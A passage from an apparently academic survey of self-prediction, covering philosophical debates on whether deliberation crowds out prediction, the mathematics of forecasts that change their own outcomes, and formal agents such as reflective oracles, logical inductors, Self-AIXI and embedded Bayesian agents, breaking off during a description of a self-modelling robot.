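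One Hangman puzzle shows a gap in people's simplified self-models. Players had to continue a half-finished game with the clue "a fruit" and the letters _A_A_A. In normal play, 90% guessed B or N next, presumably because they thought of BANANA. Among players who knew the answer but pretended not to, 78% guessed B or N when the answer was BANANA, but only 29% did when it was PAPAYA. Many of those who knew it was PAPAYA avoided P, so they realized that the word would be hard to guess, but they didn't foresee that BANANA would come to mind first. Mazor, Firestone and Phillips suggest that people have conscious access to how they weigh possibilities but not to how those possibilities occur to them. If so, people will mispredict themselves most when their choice depends on what comes to mind, as when they have to remember a survey on the day it opens.

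The cartoon resembles the low-resolution "Approximate Self", but the experiment doesn't show that the cartoon depicts the particular player. People were told to match the games of other players who had no hints, so a good model of the average player would have been enough to earn the bonus. A control for this would compare each person's pretend games with their own normal games and with a stranger's. If the pretend games resembled the player's own games more than the stranger's, the simulation would have to contain something specific to that player.

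### Predicting a choice while making it

Simulation is still a way of predicting, but a more radical objection is that someone making a choice can't, or shouldn't, predict it at all. Isaac Levi summed this up in the slogan that deliberation crowds out prediction. *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (Wlodek Rabinowicz, 2002) distinguishes two versions. The weak thesis is that people choosing among options can't be certain which one they will choose. The strong thesis, which Levi and Wolfgang Spohn defend, is that they don't assign any probabilities to the options.

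The simplest argument for the strong thesis is that such probabilities would be useless. Stephen White's *Self-Prediction in Practical Reasoning* gives the example of someone who is wondering whether to get up and judges that they will probably stay in bed. This judgment is no reason to stay there, and no reason to get up either, because if they got up because of it, it would no longer be true. As Spohn put it, people choose the act they like most, however probable it is.

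Spohn and Levi also argue from betting. Many theorists measure a person's probability for an event by the bets they would accept. Suppose a bet costs *C* and pays *S* if the event happens. If someone would be equally willing to buy or sell this bet, then their probability for the event is

*P* = *C*/*S*

A person who thinks $90 is a fair price for a bet that pays $200 if it rains tomorrow gives rain a probability of 90/200, or 45%.

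This breaks down when the bet is about the person's own choice. Suppose a man is deciding whether to go to the gym, and would go only if it earned him more than $4. A bet that costs $10 and pays $15 if he goes offers a gain of $5, so he should buy it and go. A bet that costs $4 and pays $6 offers a gain of only $2, so he should turn it down. But *C*/*S* is two thirds for both bets, so if he were betting according to a probability of going, he would treat them alike. He bets according to the size of the gain instead, so his bets don't reveal a probability.

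Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, restates his own version of the argument. Suppose a woman prefers option *a* to option *b*, and someone offers her a bet that pays *S* if she chooses *a*. She can win by choosing *a*, which she wants to do anyway, so she should be willing to pay any price up to *S* for the bet. Her probability for *a* would then be *S*/*S* = 1, meaning she is certain that she will choose it. But Levi thinks that an option is not open to people who are certain they won't take it. If so, *a* is her only option, and the rules of rational choice have nothing to rule out. The same would happen in every decision. Levi avoids this result by denying that people should assign probabilities to the options they are choosing among.

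Rabinowicz replies that being willing to do two things together doesn't mean being willing to do one of them alone. A driver behind a slow vehicle may want to change lanes and accelerate, but shouldn't accelerate if at all unsure of changing lanes. Likewise, a woman who isn't quite sure that she will choose *a* shouldn't pay the full *S* for the bet. Levi answers that she can't have such doubts if she controls both the bet and the choice. If she considers the bet separately, as a gamble on what she will do, he thinks she isn't deliberating about *a* at all.

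Rabinowicz accepts that bets can't measure how likely people think they are to choose an option, because the offer of a bet gives them a new motive and so changes the probability, which is a case of feedback. But he doesn't think this shows that people have no such probabilities. A cold thermometer changes the temperature of a thimbleful of hot water, but the water still had a temperature beforehand. Economists face the same measurement problem when they pay people for accurate forecasts of their own work, since the payment can change how people work.

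Rabinowicz describes an arrangement that could measure the probability without changing it. Suppose the man agrees to trade a bet that pays *S* if he goes to the gym, at a fixed price *C*, with no idea whether he will have to buy or sell it. If *P* is his probability of going, buying is worth *PS* − *C* to him on average, and selling is worth *C* − *PS*. If he accepts only when he would not expect to lose either way, neither amount can be negative, so *P* must equal *C*/*S*. For example, if he accepts a price of $9 for a bet that pays $20, he must think he has a 45% chance of going. In practice he would usually have some idea which side he would get, and that would give him a motive to go or stay away. So the arrangement shows that the probability makes sense, but not that anyone could easily measure it.

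### What the probability could be for

Levi ultimately holds that people can have such probabilities, but that they play no role in deliberation. James Joyce partly agrees. *Heart of DARCness* (Liu and Price, 2019) quotes him as calling it absurd to argue "I am likely (unlikely) to A, so I should A". But Joyce thinks that forming an intention involves forming a belief about what one will do, and that this belief helps make itself true. *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* (Joyce, 2007) argues that deliberating agents are therefore free to believe what they want about their own actions. For example, a woman who has skipped the gym every Friday for a year has strong evidence that she will skip it this Friday, but by deciding to go, she creates new evidence that can outweigh the old.

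Rabinowicz suggests two uses for the probabilities people assign to their own choices. If people think they are very unlikely to choose an unattractive option, they can save time by no longer considering it. The probabilities also explain why people waver over some decisions. In a well-known puzzle, a man believes that Death has foreseen which of two cities he will be in and is waiting for him there. The more inclined he becomes to flee to Aleppo, the more likely it seems that Death is in Aleppo, and the better it looks to stay in Damascus. Once he leans towards Damascus, the same thing happens in reverse. To explain his wavering, we have to suppose that he keeps track of what he is likely to do.

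In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Alan Hájek (2016) argues that the strong thesis would leave strange gaps in people's beliefs. Liu and Price quote several of his examples. A man is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and knows that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can't have a probability for going to Iraq, he can't have one for her worrying either. Hájek also finds it odd that the person with the best evidence about a choice should be the only one unable to predict it. And someone with a reasonable forecast in the morning would have to lose it when they begin to deliberate in the evening, despite having learned nothing that counts against it.

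Liu and Price reply that such gaps are common. Suppose a detective is 75% confident that the butler did it, then finds new evidence and spends the afternoon thinking it through. It would be misleading to say that she is still 75% confident during that afternoon, because she remembers the figure but has stopped relying on it. They think people deciding what to do are in a similar position, so the dispute is partly about whether a suspended estimate still counts as a probability.

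Liu and Price also draw a deeper reason for the thesis from the philosopher Richard Moran. People asked whether they believe it is raining normally look out of the window instead of examining their own minds. Moran calls this transparency, because they answer a question about their belief by answering one about the world. Similarly, people asked what they are going to do now normally consider what would be best to do. Liu and Price imagine a guest at a bed and breakfast whose host asks whether he will have toast today, and whether he expects to have toast tomorrow. He answers the first question by placing an order and the second by making a forecast. If the host then asked whether he *expects* to order toast today, he could only treat it as the first question again. His phone might predict his order, but its forecast wouldn't commit him to paying for the toast.

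In the draft paper *Prediction and Decision*, Pamela Hieronymi (2026) rejects even the weak thesis. She thinks philosophers have gone wrong by talking about separate "standpoints", as if people had to stop observing themselves before they could decide. She distinguishes prediction from decision by the reasons each rests on. A tennis player who predicts that she will lose a match relies on evidence about whether she *will* lose, such as her opponent's better serve, while a player who decides to lose relies on reasons that bear on whether *to* lose, such as a bribe. Neither kind of reason can replace the other, but someone can consider both at once.

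In one of Hieronymi's examples, a woman is struggling to decide whether to adopt a child. Her best friend is certain she will adopt, and the woman trusts her friend's judgment enough to be certain too. She still has to find the reasons convincing and make the decision. Deciding still has a point because she knows the outcome depends on her decision. It would be pointless only if the outcome were the same whatever she decided, as with a genetic disease she can't prevent. This is a good reply to Levi's claim that an option is closed to anyone certain of not taking it. But it doesn't show that the certainty helps her decide, and the example works only because her confidence comes from her friend rather than her own view of the reasons.

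### Choices that lie ahead

Levi's argument about deliberation covers only the choice a person is making now, as White points out. Levi allows people to predict their own future choices just as they predict other people's. Someone deciding whether to phone their mother can still predict how they will behave during the call. In the studies of voting, charity and household projects, people mostly predicted what they would do days, weeks or months later, so the strong thesis does not apply to those predictions.

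If bets were the only way to measure probability, the betting argument would seem to show that people have no probabilities for their future acts either, which is more than Levi wants to claim. A bet on going to the gym next Friday also gives a person a motive to go. Rabinowicz considers avoiding this problem by imagining that the person forgets the bet immediately after making it. This allows forecasts about next Friday, but not about a choice made at the same moment as the bet, because the person has no time to forget.

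Neither objection applies to habits. A man who brushes his teeth every night will do so tonight without deliberating, so he has no decision to simulate and no deliberation for a prediction to interfere with. He would naturally predict it from a trait summary or a rough count of past occasions. The same is true of predicting whether he'll be home by nine when the main uncertainty is the trains.

Even so, a question about the distant future can prompt a decision. A student who hears "Will you buy a daffodil?" may consider whether to buy one, decide to, and say yes. The answer would then express an intention. This could partly explain why people's forecasts follow the strength of their intentions so closely.

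The form of the answers offers a rough test of whether people were deciding or forecasting, because people don't decide in percentages. Nearly two thirds of the hardware store shoppers put their chance of finishing at 100%, which is what people who had simply made up their minds would say. The telephone respondents averaged 67%, and many of them must have given figures between 0% and 100%, because the variance would have been about 2.6 times as large if they had all chosen one extreme or the other. They were at least partly forecasting and still greatly overestimated their chances, so mistaking a decision for a forecast can't explain all of the optimism.

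### Promises one may break

A few philosophers extend the objection to future acts that are up to the person. White imagines a friend who has come into a large sum of money and says he will probably gamble it away at the track. The friend agrees that saving it would be better, but he is only predicting what he will do, and anyone who knows him would predict the same. His forecast may be accurate, but something is wrong with his attitude, because he is speculating about a choice that is his to make.

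Berislav Marušić has given the fullest account of what is wrong with using evidence to predict one's own choices. He calls it "epistemic evasion" when people look to evidence to tell them what they will do, when they should be deciding on the basis of reasons. They treat something that is up to them as if it were not. This matters most for promises and resolutions. A smoker who promises to quit may know that most people who try to quit fail. On Marušić's view, the smoker should take this as a sign of how hard quitting will be and plan for it, but should not predict failure from it.

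White thinks this goes too far. Suppose a man knows from experience that he is usually cruel to his mother on the telephone. He wonders whether to call her on Mother's Day or send an email. He can resolve now to be kind, but he has good reason to think he will abandon the resolution during the call. In admitting this, he recognizes that he can't settle today how he will treat her on the call, but he doesn't deny that he would be responsible for what he says.

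Some invented values show how the forecast can guide him. Let a kind call be worth 10, an email 4 and a cruel call −20. If the chance that he will be cruel is *p*, the average value of calling is

10(1 − *p*) − 20*p* = 10 − 30*p*

This is greater than 4 only if *p* is below 20%. If he has been cruel in seven calls out of ten, he should send the email. If he had relied on his present good intentions instead of his record, he would have called.

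But White thinks there are limits on how people may use forecasts of their own bad behavior. In another of his examples, Pierre has learned a friend's embarrassing secret and knows that he is bad at keeping secrets. He reasons that since he will almost certainly betray her eventually, he may as well do it now, when the story will get a laugh. Suppose lasting loyalty is worth 10, a betrayal −10 and the laugh 2, and Pierre has a 95% chance of betraying her later if he doesn't do so now. Trying to stay loyal is worth 0.5 − 9.5 = −9 on average, and telling the story now is worth −10 + 2 = −8, so telling it now has the higher expected value.

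White leaves the laugh out of the calculation. If Pierre were a better friend, the laugh would not be a good enough reason to betray her, and his own weakness can't make it one. Without the laugh, telling the secret now is worth −10, so he should try to keep it. White calls this an anti-opportunism constraint because it stops people from benefiting from their own expected failures. The email meets this constraint because sparing his mother's feelings would matter to the man even if he could trust himself. Pierre could also justify telling the secret now if he expected to reveal it later in a way that would hurt his friend more.

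Forecasting failure can also help cause it. White describes Patty, who is trying to stop smoking but keeps her last pack of cigarettes because she thinks she will probably start again and a new pack would cost $10. Her forecast may be well founded, but acting on it leaves cigarettes within reach when she next craves one, so she is more likely to relapse than if she had thrown them away. She can't work out how much more likely from her past failed attempts unless she kept a pack during some of them and not others.

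Hieronymi thinks a person's record can serve both as a warning about difficulty, as Marušić wants, and as grounds for a forecast. A procrastinating professor who has good reason to write a book review, but strong evidence that he won't, has two incompatible views of his future. He can remove the conflict by giving himself more reason to finish, for example with a side bet that he will. If nothing like that would work, he should decline the review. Simply resolving harder would be irresponsible, since his failure would also burden other people. He can't substitute the forecast for a decision. If he accepts the review and then doesn't write it, he will have chosen not to write it each time he put it off.

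So a promise requires both a decision and a forecast, and the forecast must be based on something other than the decision. Self-simulation may not be enough, because a person who imagines next month's choice with this month's enthusiasm will imagine keeping the promise. A record of past promises is less flattering and easier to consult. People who ignore that record also have little reason to take precautions, which may be why the students trying to save would pay so little for help.

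## Mathematical results on agents that predict themselves

White's smoker Patty made a relapse more likely by expecting one. A prediction can also make its outcome less likely, as when someone who is told they will fail works harder to prove it wrong. In the extreme case, a contrary agent always does the opposite of what it is told it will do, so every yes-or-no forecast it hears is false.

The proof takes a few lines. Write the forecast as *p*, where 1 means "it will act" and 0 means "it will not". The contrary agent's response to *p* is

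*f*(*p*) = 1 − *p*

The agent responds to a forecast *p* with 1 − *p*, so a correct forecast requires *p* = 1 − *p*, which gives *p* = 1/2. But a yes-or-no forecast has to be 0 or 1, so neither can be correct. The proof holds however the forecaster works, so a faster computer or a complete scan of the agent's brain would not help.

Karl Popper and Donald MacKay published early versions of this argument. Popper argued in 1950 that even a calculating machine that obeys classical physics cannot predict all of its own future states. MacKay argued in 1960 that a forecast of someone's choice might be correct as long as nobody told them about it, but they would still not be right to believe it, because believing it would change the brain state it was based on.

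An observer who knows what the contrary agent has heard can predict it perfectly, and can even tell it, "You will do the opposite of any yes-or-no forecast you hear." But nobody can give the agent a plain "yes" or "no" forecast that stays true once the agent has heard it.

A smaller self-model removes the regress but does not solve this problem. Suppose the agent's entire self-model is the sentence "I usually accept invitations". If the agent uses it to predict that it will accept an invitation and then does the opposite, the prediction is as wrong as one from an exact copy would have been.

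The usual measures of accuracy give odd results for an agent that always does the opposite of what its self-model predicts. If the self-model predicts "yes" on half of all occasions, the agent acts on the other half. The predicted and actual rates then match, so the level error is zero even though every prediction is wrong. The ranking accuracy is −1, so an observer could get every case right by reversing the forecast. The agent can't do the same, because it would react to the reversed forecast as well.

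### Correcting a forecast that changes the outcome

Most feedback is milder, and forecasts can take values between 0 and 1. Suppose a man hears each morning how likely he is to go running, and a confident forecast makes him complacent. Once he knows the forecast *p*, his chance of running is

*f*(*p*) = 0.8 − 0.5*p*

A model that ignores feedback forecasts 0.8. When he hears this, his chance falls to 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, so the forecast is 40 points too high. The forecaster might then announce the rate just observed and keep correcting the forecast this way.

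| Forecast he hears | Actual rate |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 |
| 0.55 | 0.525 |

The forecasts converge on the fixed point, where *p* = 0.8 − 0.5*p*, so 1.5*p* = 0.8 and *p* is about 0.533. Each new forecast is on the other side of the fixed point from the last one and half as far away.

If the response is a straight line, *f*(*p*) = *a* + *bp*, each correction multiplies the forecast's distance from the fixed point by *b*, so repeated correction converges if *b* is between −1 and 1. If *b* is −1, as when the man runs with probability 1 − *p*, a first forecast of 0.8 is corrected to 0.2, and the forecasts then alternate between 0.8 and 0.2 forever, although 0.5 would have been correct.

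Stronger reactions drive the forecasts away from the fixed point. If the response is 1.4 − 1.6*p*, kept between 0 and 1, the fixed point is about 0.538. Starting from 0.6, the corrected forecasts are 0.44, 0.70, 0.29 and 0.94, and then they alternate between 0 and 1. If the forecaster moves only halfway to the observed rate each time, the forecasts go from 0.6 to 0.52, 0.544 and 0.537, converging on the fixed point.

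Caution does not help in the same way when a confident forecast makes the act much more likely. With the response −0.3 + 1.6*p*, again kept between 0 and 1, the correct forecasts are 0, 0.5 and 1. A forecaster who starts at 0.55 ends at 1, and one who starts at 0.45 ends at 0. Smaller steps only delay this. Both final forecasts are correct, but which one a forecaster reaches depends on an almost arbitrary first guess.

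Correcting from experience is also slow. If the man hears the same forecast on 100 mornings, chance will typically shift the observed rate by about five percentage points, as much as the whole correction from 0.5 to 0.55. Someone who already knew the rule 0.8 − 0.5*p* could solve for 0.533 directly. This rule is a self-model that accounts for the forecast's effect on behavior, even though it consists of two numbers and contains no model of itself. A person who knows that they slack off when they feel sure of themselves has a rough version of such a rule.

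An incorrect forecast can be more useful than a correct one. A forecast of 0.533 has zero level error, meaning that the man runs on about 53% of mornings if he believes it, but he would run on 80% if he were certain that he wouldn't.

If a person's chance of acting changes smoothly with the forecast, at least one correct forecast must exist. The true chance can't be lower than a forecast of 0% or higher than a forecast of 100%, so the two must be equal at some forecast from 0% to 100%. If the chance jumps suddenly, there may be no correct forecast. For example, every forecast is wrong for someone who acts if the forecast is below 50% and refrains if it is 50% or more.

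### Oracles that answer at random

A computer program can easily behave like this by looking up its own predicted output and returning something else. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, dealt with such programs by imagining an oracle, a device that answers questions an ordinary program may be unable to settle. They wanted a foundation for game theory in which players are ordinary parts of the world.

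A program *M* with access to the oracle outputs 0 or 1, perhaps at random. Any program, including *M* itself, may ask the oracle whether the probability that *M* outputs 1 is greater than some number *p*. The oracle is reflective if it obeys these rules for every such question:

- If the probability is greater than *p*, it answers yes.
- If the probability is less than *p*, it answers no.
- If the probability is exactly *p*, it may answer at random, with any odds.

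Now let *M* be a program that queries the oracle on whether *M* will output 1 with a probability above 0.5, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, *M* would never output 1, and if it always answered no, *M* would always output 1, so the oracle would be wrong either way. It can only be consistent by answering yes with probability 0.5. *M* then outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.5, which is the case where the rules allow a random answer.

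The oracle's probability of answering yes depends on the threshold in the query. If *M* uses 0.8 instead, it must output 1 with probability 0.8, so the oracle answers yes with probability 0.2. Other programs can find *M*'s probability of outputting 1 by querying the oracle about whether it is above 0.5, then above 0.75, and so on, narrowing the range each time.

A compliant program, which outputs 1 after a yes and 0 after a no, has the opposite problem of too many consistent behaviors. If it asks whether it outputs 1 with probability above 0.5, it could consistently output 1 always, never or half the time. The result depends on which reflective oracle it uses, and the definition doesn't favor any of them.

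Fallenstein and colleagues proved that a reflective oracle exists and showed how a program can use one to choose between two actions. The program builds a biased coin that favors 1 when action 1 has the higher expected value, then queries the oracle about whether the coin's bias is above one half. When several programs choose this way, their choices form a Nash equilibrium, meaning none could do better by changing only its own behavior. In Matching Pennies, for example, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. The players cannot both perfectly predict a definite move by the other, and the oracle makes each of them play heads half the time.

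This proves that consistent self-prediction is possible in principle, but not that anyone can build the oracle. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses a version that is limit-computable, which means a program can keep revising its estimates so that they approach the right values, but nobody can tell in advance how long it will take to reach a given precision. For some finite sets of questions, Fallenstein and colleagues turned the task into finding a Nash equilibrium, which computers can do. The contrary program's single question, for example, becomes a game with three players.

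### Beliefs about one's own beliefs

Logical induction requires no oracle and is the fullest answer so far to the objection that the "Approximate Self" needs a theory of logical uncertainty. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and revises these probabilities daily. Some of the statements are about what a long computation will output, so an agent could use the program to estimate its own decision before reaching it.

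"Logical Induction" defines good reasoning by analogy with a stock market. Each statement is a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A program's probability for the statement is the share's price, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. The program is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trading strategy that risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profits from its prices. If the program kept pricing "this digit of pi is a 7" at 50 cents, a trader could make unlimited profits by selling those shares, so a logical inductor's prices settle at about 10 cents for digits that nobody can predict efficiently.

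The program also handles statements that are true only when their own price is low. Let *S* be the statement "today's price of *S* is below 50 cents". If the price is 30 cents, *S* is true, and buyers gain 70 cents. If the price is 80 cents, *S* is false, and sellers keep the 80 cents. Traders could exploit either mistake repeatedly with new statements of this kind, so the prices of such statements must approach 50 cents. They end up so close to 50 cents that no efficient trader can profit from knowing which side they are on.

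Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can be a logical inductor, and that logical inductors estimate their own current probabilities with increasing precision. Each day the program searches for prices that leave the traders almost no way to gain. This search works, as in the running example, because the traders' orders have to change smoothly with the prices.

They also proved that a logical inductor learns to trust its later beliefs, which takes more than expecting those beliefs to be right on average. Suppose a reasoner gives a statement a probability of 50% today. It thinks that tomorrow it is equally likely to be certain the statement is true or certain it is false, and that it will be wrong either way. Its expected probability tomorrow is also 50%, yet it doesn't trust its future self. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) gives a condition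 that rules this out. Roughly, if the reasoner supposes that its later probability will be above 80%, it should now give the statement at least 80%.

The 80% threshold in the condition has to be slightly blurred. If it were exact, a reasoner could consider the statement "my later probability for this statement will be below 80%". If the later probability is 80% or more, the statement is false, so the reasoner could not trust that probability. Reflective oracles need a similar allowance, which lets them answer at random only when a probability exactly equals the threshold.

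These results are encouraging for someone with a rough self-model, but they are hard to apply. They show that a reasoner can have sensible probabilities about its own unfinished computations without paradox. However, the guarantees concern the long run, so they don't establish how far to trust a particular prediction made now, such as "I would probably decline". Garrabrant and colleagues describe the account as "ultimately impractical". The program uses its resources inefficiently, converges slowly, and does not make decisions.

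### Self-AIXI and the habits of an ideal agent

A decision-making agent has to use its predictions about itself. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is an idealized agent that considers every computable environment it might be in, gives simpler ones more weight, and plans the best sequence of actions. It has no self-model because it assumes it will always choose whatever turns out to be best.

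Elliot Catt and colleagues replaced most of this planning with self-prediction in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023). Their agent, Self-AIXI, keeps a weighted set of hypotheses about its environment and another about its own policy, the rule by which it turns situations into actions. It learns which policies fit its past behavior. Before each action *a*, it estimates

*Q*(*a*) = the expected reward of doing *a* now and then behaving as the self-model predicts

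and chooses the action with the highest *Q*. With four possible actions at each step, planning ten steps ahead means comparing 4¹⁰ sequences, over a million, even before considering how the environment might respond. Self-AIXI compares four actions and leaves the remaining steps to its self-model.

The earlier example of a man who might be cruel to his mother on the telephone shows how AIXI and Self-AIXI differ. A kind call was worth 10, an email 4 and a cruel call −20. AIXI would call, because it would assume that it would be kind during the call. Self-AIXI would value the call at −11 and send the email if its self-model gave a 70% chance of cruelty.

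That is wise for a man with a long record of cruelty, but Self-AIXI's self-model may be wrong. During a call it would choose kindness, which is worth more, and its self-model would improve, but it doesn't learn this as long as it sends emails instead.

When nothing traps the agent in this way, it can learn to look further ahead. At first it improves on its habits by looking one step ahead. Once its self-model predicts this improved behavior, looking one step beyond the self-model amounts to looking two steps ahead, and so on. Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI eventually does as well as AIXI, but only under two strong assumptions: the self-model includes the policy that the agent really follows, and untypical actions cannot lead to situations that the self-model would handle much worse than the best policy.

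### Whether the true self is among the hypotheses

An agent that learns by weighing hypotheses can be sure of learning the truth only if it gives the truth some probability at the start. Game theorists call this condition a grain of truth. The condition is hard to guarantee when the agent is predicting itself, because its behavior depends on which hypotheses it considers.

Suppose a machine always does the opposite of what it predicts is more likely, and it starts with two hypotheses about itself, "I always act" at 60% and "I never act" at 40%. On the first day it predicts that it will act, so it doesn't, which rules out "I always act". On the second day it assigns 100% to not acting, so it acts, which rules out "I never act" and leaves it with no hypotheses.

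A programmer might add a hypothesis that fits this record, "I act every second day, starting on day two". Suppose the three probabilities are then 40%, 30% and 30%. On the first day the machine gives a 60% chance to not acting, so it acts, and the new hypothesis is immediately wrong. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes the same circular problem for two agents that model each other. Each time one agent adds hypotheses to its list, its behavior changes, and the other's list may become incomplete again.

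When the definite hypotheses have failed, the machine can still use the hypothesis "I act at random, half the time." It then expects to act with a probability of 50%, so neither option is more likely and there is no prediction for it to defy. The hypothesis is true if the machine then flips a coin, but false if it always acts in such cases.

Wyeth and colleagues used reflective oracles to extend this solution to a set of policies that includes every computable policy and the best policies for agents that consider the whole set. They used this set to build a version of Self-AIXI with consistent beliefs about its own policy, which meets the first of Catt and colleagues' assumptions. But the agent needs the oracle, so no computer can run it exactly.

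The other assumption is false in some cases. Meulemans and colleagues proved that in some computable environments Self-AIXI never reaches the best policy, even with a grain of truth. Their proof uses an agent whose pessimistic beliefs stop it from trying the actions that would correct them, as in the telephone example. It disproves Catt and colleagues' conjecture that only exotic sets of hypotheses would violate the assumption.

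### Random exploration, a result from 2026

Kim and Lee (2026) solved this second problem in *A Model-Free Universal AI*. They made Self-AIXI occasionally choose an action at random and proved, without the assumption about untypical actions, that it then eventually comes close to the best possible performance. Their proof still assumes a grain of truth.

In the telephone example, suppose the agent acts at random 10% of the time, choosing either of its two options with equal probability. Even if it prefers the email, it calls on 5% of occasions. During a call it is kind 95% of the time, so it learns that a call is worth

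0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5

The agent then prefers to call, and sends an email only 5% of the time. Its average result is 0.95 × 8.5 + 0.05 × 4, or about 8.3, compared with 10 for an agent that always makes a kind call. The random actions that correct its false self-image also keep its average below 10. Less exploration would narrow this gap, but the agent would take longer to make its first call. Meulemans and colleagues also warn that random exploration can be unsafe, because some mistakes cannot be undone.

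Kim and Lee also designed an agent, AIQI, that has no explicit model of its environment or its policy. It predicts only how much reward will follow each action, and it usually takes the action with the highest predicted reward. They proved that it too eventually comes close to the best possible performance, and tested a computable approximation of it.

The proof's conditions are demanding. Suppose each step counts for 10% less than the one before, and AIQI is to come within 0.1 of the best score on a scale from 0 to 1. The proof then requires AIQI to act at random on no more than one step in 1,000, distinguish at least 1,000 levels of reward, and predict the total reward over 66 steps. It sets no limit on how long AIQI may take to learn.

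AIQI's self-model is about as simple as one could be, since it contains no traits, intentions or description of the agent. It still needs a grain of truth, because the reward it has to predict for an action depends on what AIQI does next, which depends on its later predictions.

### Agents that include themselves in the world

Self-AIXI learns about itself and about its environment separately. Meulemans and colleagues combine the two in what they call embedded Bayesian agents. Each hypothesis describes a whole "universe", which generates both the agent's actions and what it observes. If *h* is the history so far, *a* an action and *e* an observation, the agent's combined predictions ρ divide into

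ρ(*a* | *h*), the self-model, and ρ(*e* | *h*, *a*), the environment model

The vertical bar means "given". After each step, the agent revises its beliefs about the universe using both what it did and what it saw.

Its own actions can therefore tell it something about the world. Suppose it plays a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 3, mutual defection 1, defecting against a cooperator 5 and cooperating with a defector 0. It believes that the other player is an exact copy of itself with probability *s*, and otherwise a stranger who cooperates half the time. Its own choice does not change this probability. A copy will do whatever it does, so

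value of cooperating = 3*s* + 1.5(1 − *s*)

value of defecting = *s* + 3(1 − *s*)

Cooperating has the higher value if *s* is above 3/7, or about 43%. Self-AIXI would always defect in a single game, because it doesn't treat its own action as evidence about the other player. Many decision theorists would defend Self-AIXI because cooperating does not cause the copy to cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues reply that an agent inside the world should use everything it can learn about that world from its own choice.

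They proved that if the agent's hypotheses include the true universe, its predictions of both itself and its surroundings become accurate. Its total prediction loss is also limited. If the shortest program for the universe is 1,000 bits long, the loss adds up to at most about 1,000 bits, however long the agent lives. An agent whose behavior and surroundings have a short description can therefore learn to predict itself with few mistakes.

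Meulemans and colleagues also require the agent to give every possible history a nonzero probability. To compare two actions, the agent has to calculate what would follow from each. If it gives action *a* zero probability, ρ(*e* | *h*, *a*) is undefined, because calculating it would mean dividing by zero. In this model, people could deliberate while predicting their choice, but not while being absolutely certain of it. This recalls Isaac Levi's claim that an option is closed to someone who is certain not to take it.

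One version of the embedded agent plans over an unlimited future and ignores its self-model when choosing, although the self-model still learns to predict its choices. Another looks only one step ahead and relies on its self-model for the rest, as Self-AIXI does. This second version can fall into the same trap, and treating actions as evidence can make the trap worse. For example, an agent might believe that only agents in terrible universes break their habits. It would then take breaking a habit as evidence that its own universe is terrible, so it would never break one and never discover its mistake.

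Meulemans and colleagues use either a reflective oracle or a new device, the reflective universal inductor, to include the true universe among the hypotheses. The inductor, which they proved exists, answers questions about the agent's own combined predictions, some of which concern agents that use the same inductor. Neither version can run on a computer, and all the agents in a world must share the same oracle, so much of the agreement between their predictions is built in before they interact.

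### Leaving the self out or making it consistent

The designs differ in whether a prediction's truth can depend on the prediction itself.

| Design | Treatment of self-reference | Can a computer run it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rough self-model that ignores feedback | Avoids it | Yes, cheaply |
| AIXI | Avoids it by planning instead of predicting itself | No |
| Reflective oracle | Accepts it and answers at random where necessary | Only for limited sets of questions |
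| Logical induction | Accepts it and becomes consistent over time | Yes, but far too slowly to be useful |
| Self-AIXI | Accepts it through a separate self-model | Not exactly |
| AIQI | Accepts it without an explicit self-model | As an approximation |
| Embedded Bayesian agent | Accepts it by including itself in the world | No |

Avoiding self-reference makes the most sense when feedback is weak. If the man's chance of running were 0.8 − 0.05*p, a model that ignored feedback would predict 0.8 when the true rate was 0.76, an error of four percentage points. People's predictions about finishing household projects were off by several times as much. Unless those predictions had large effects on what people did, a better record of past projects would have helped them more than allowing for feedback.

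Accepting self-reference makes more sense when an agent uses its forecasts to choose its actions, or when several agents predict one another. Every decision then involves feedback between forecasts and actions, and the contrary agent shows that ignoring this feedback can make every forecast wrong. The proofs of consistent self-prediction show that an agent can be part of what it predicts without contradiction, but not that a limited agent will find consistent predictions in a reasonable time.

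A rule such as 0.8 − 0.5*p* falls between these strategies. The agent treats its forecast as one more influence on its behavior and solves for a value that stays true once the forecast is made, without using a copy of itself or an oracle. This works as long as its behavior changes smoothly with the forecast and it has tried enough different forecasts to learn how its behavior responds.

Meulemans and colleagues regard neural networks that predict both actions and observations as a practical counterpart to their own design. Such a network makes predictions without simulating itself, so it doesn't start an endless loop. But it probably lacks a grain of truth, meaning that the possibilities it considers include the true agent only approximately. Meulemans and colleagues leave open how well self-prediction works in that case.

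## Robots and planning programs with simplified self-models

Most of the ideal agents that can predict themselves consistently can't run on any computer. Working machines use two kinds of much cruder self-models. A body model predicts what will happen if the machine gives a certain command, for example where a robot's hand will be if the robot bends its elbow by 30 degrees. A policy model predicts which command the machine will give.

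Only a policy model forecasts the machine's own choices, but body models are easier to check because anyone can measure where the hand went. Body models also show how a machine can learn about itself and correct an outdated self-model. They avoid the regress easily, since the hand's final position depends on the joints and motors, and the model can therefore leave out the program that uses it.

### A robot that worked out its own shape

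In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson presented a four-legged robot that had to work out how its parts fitted together. It had eight motorized joints, each with a sensor, and two more sensors that measured its body's tilt.

The robot made a random movement and recorded its tilt. Its program then built 15 candidate self-models, each a simulated body with a possible arrangement of limbs, and adjusted them to fit the record. Next it searched for a movement for which the candidates' predictions differed most, since the result would rule out more of them. After 16 movements, it used the best candidate to plan a way of walking.

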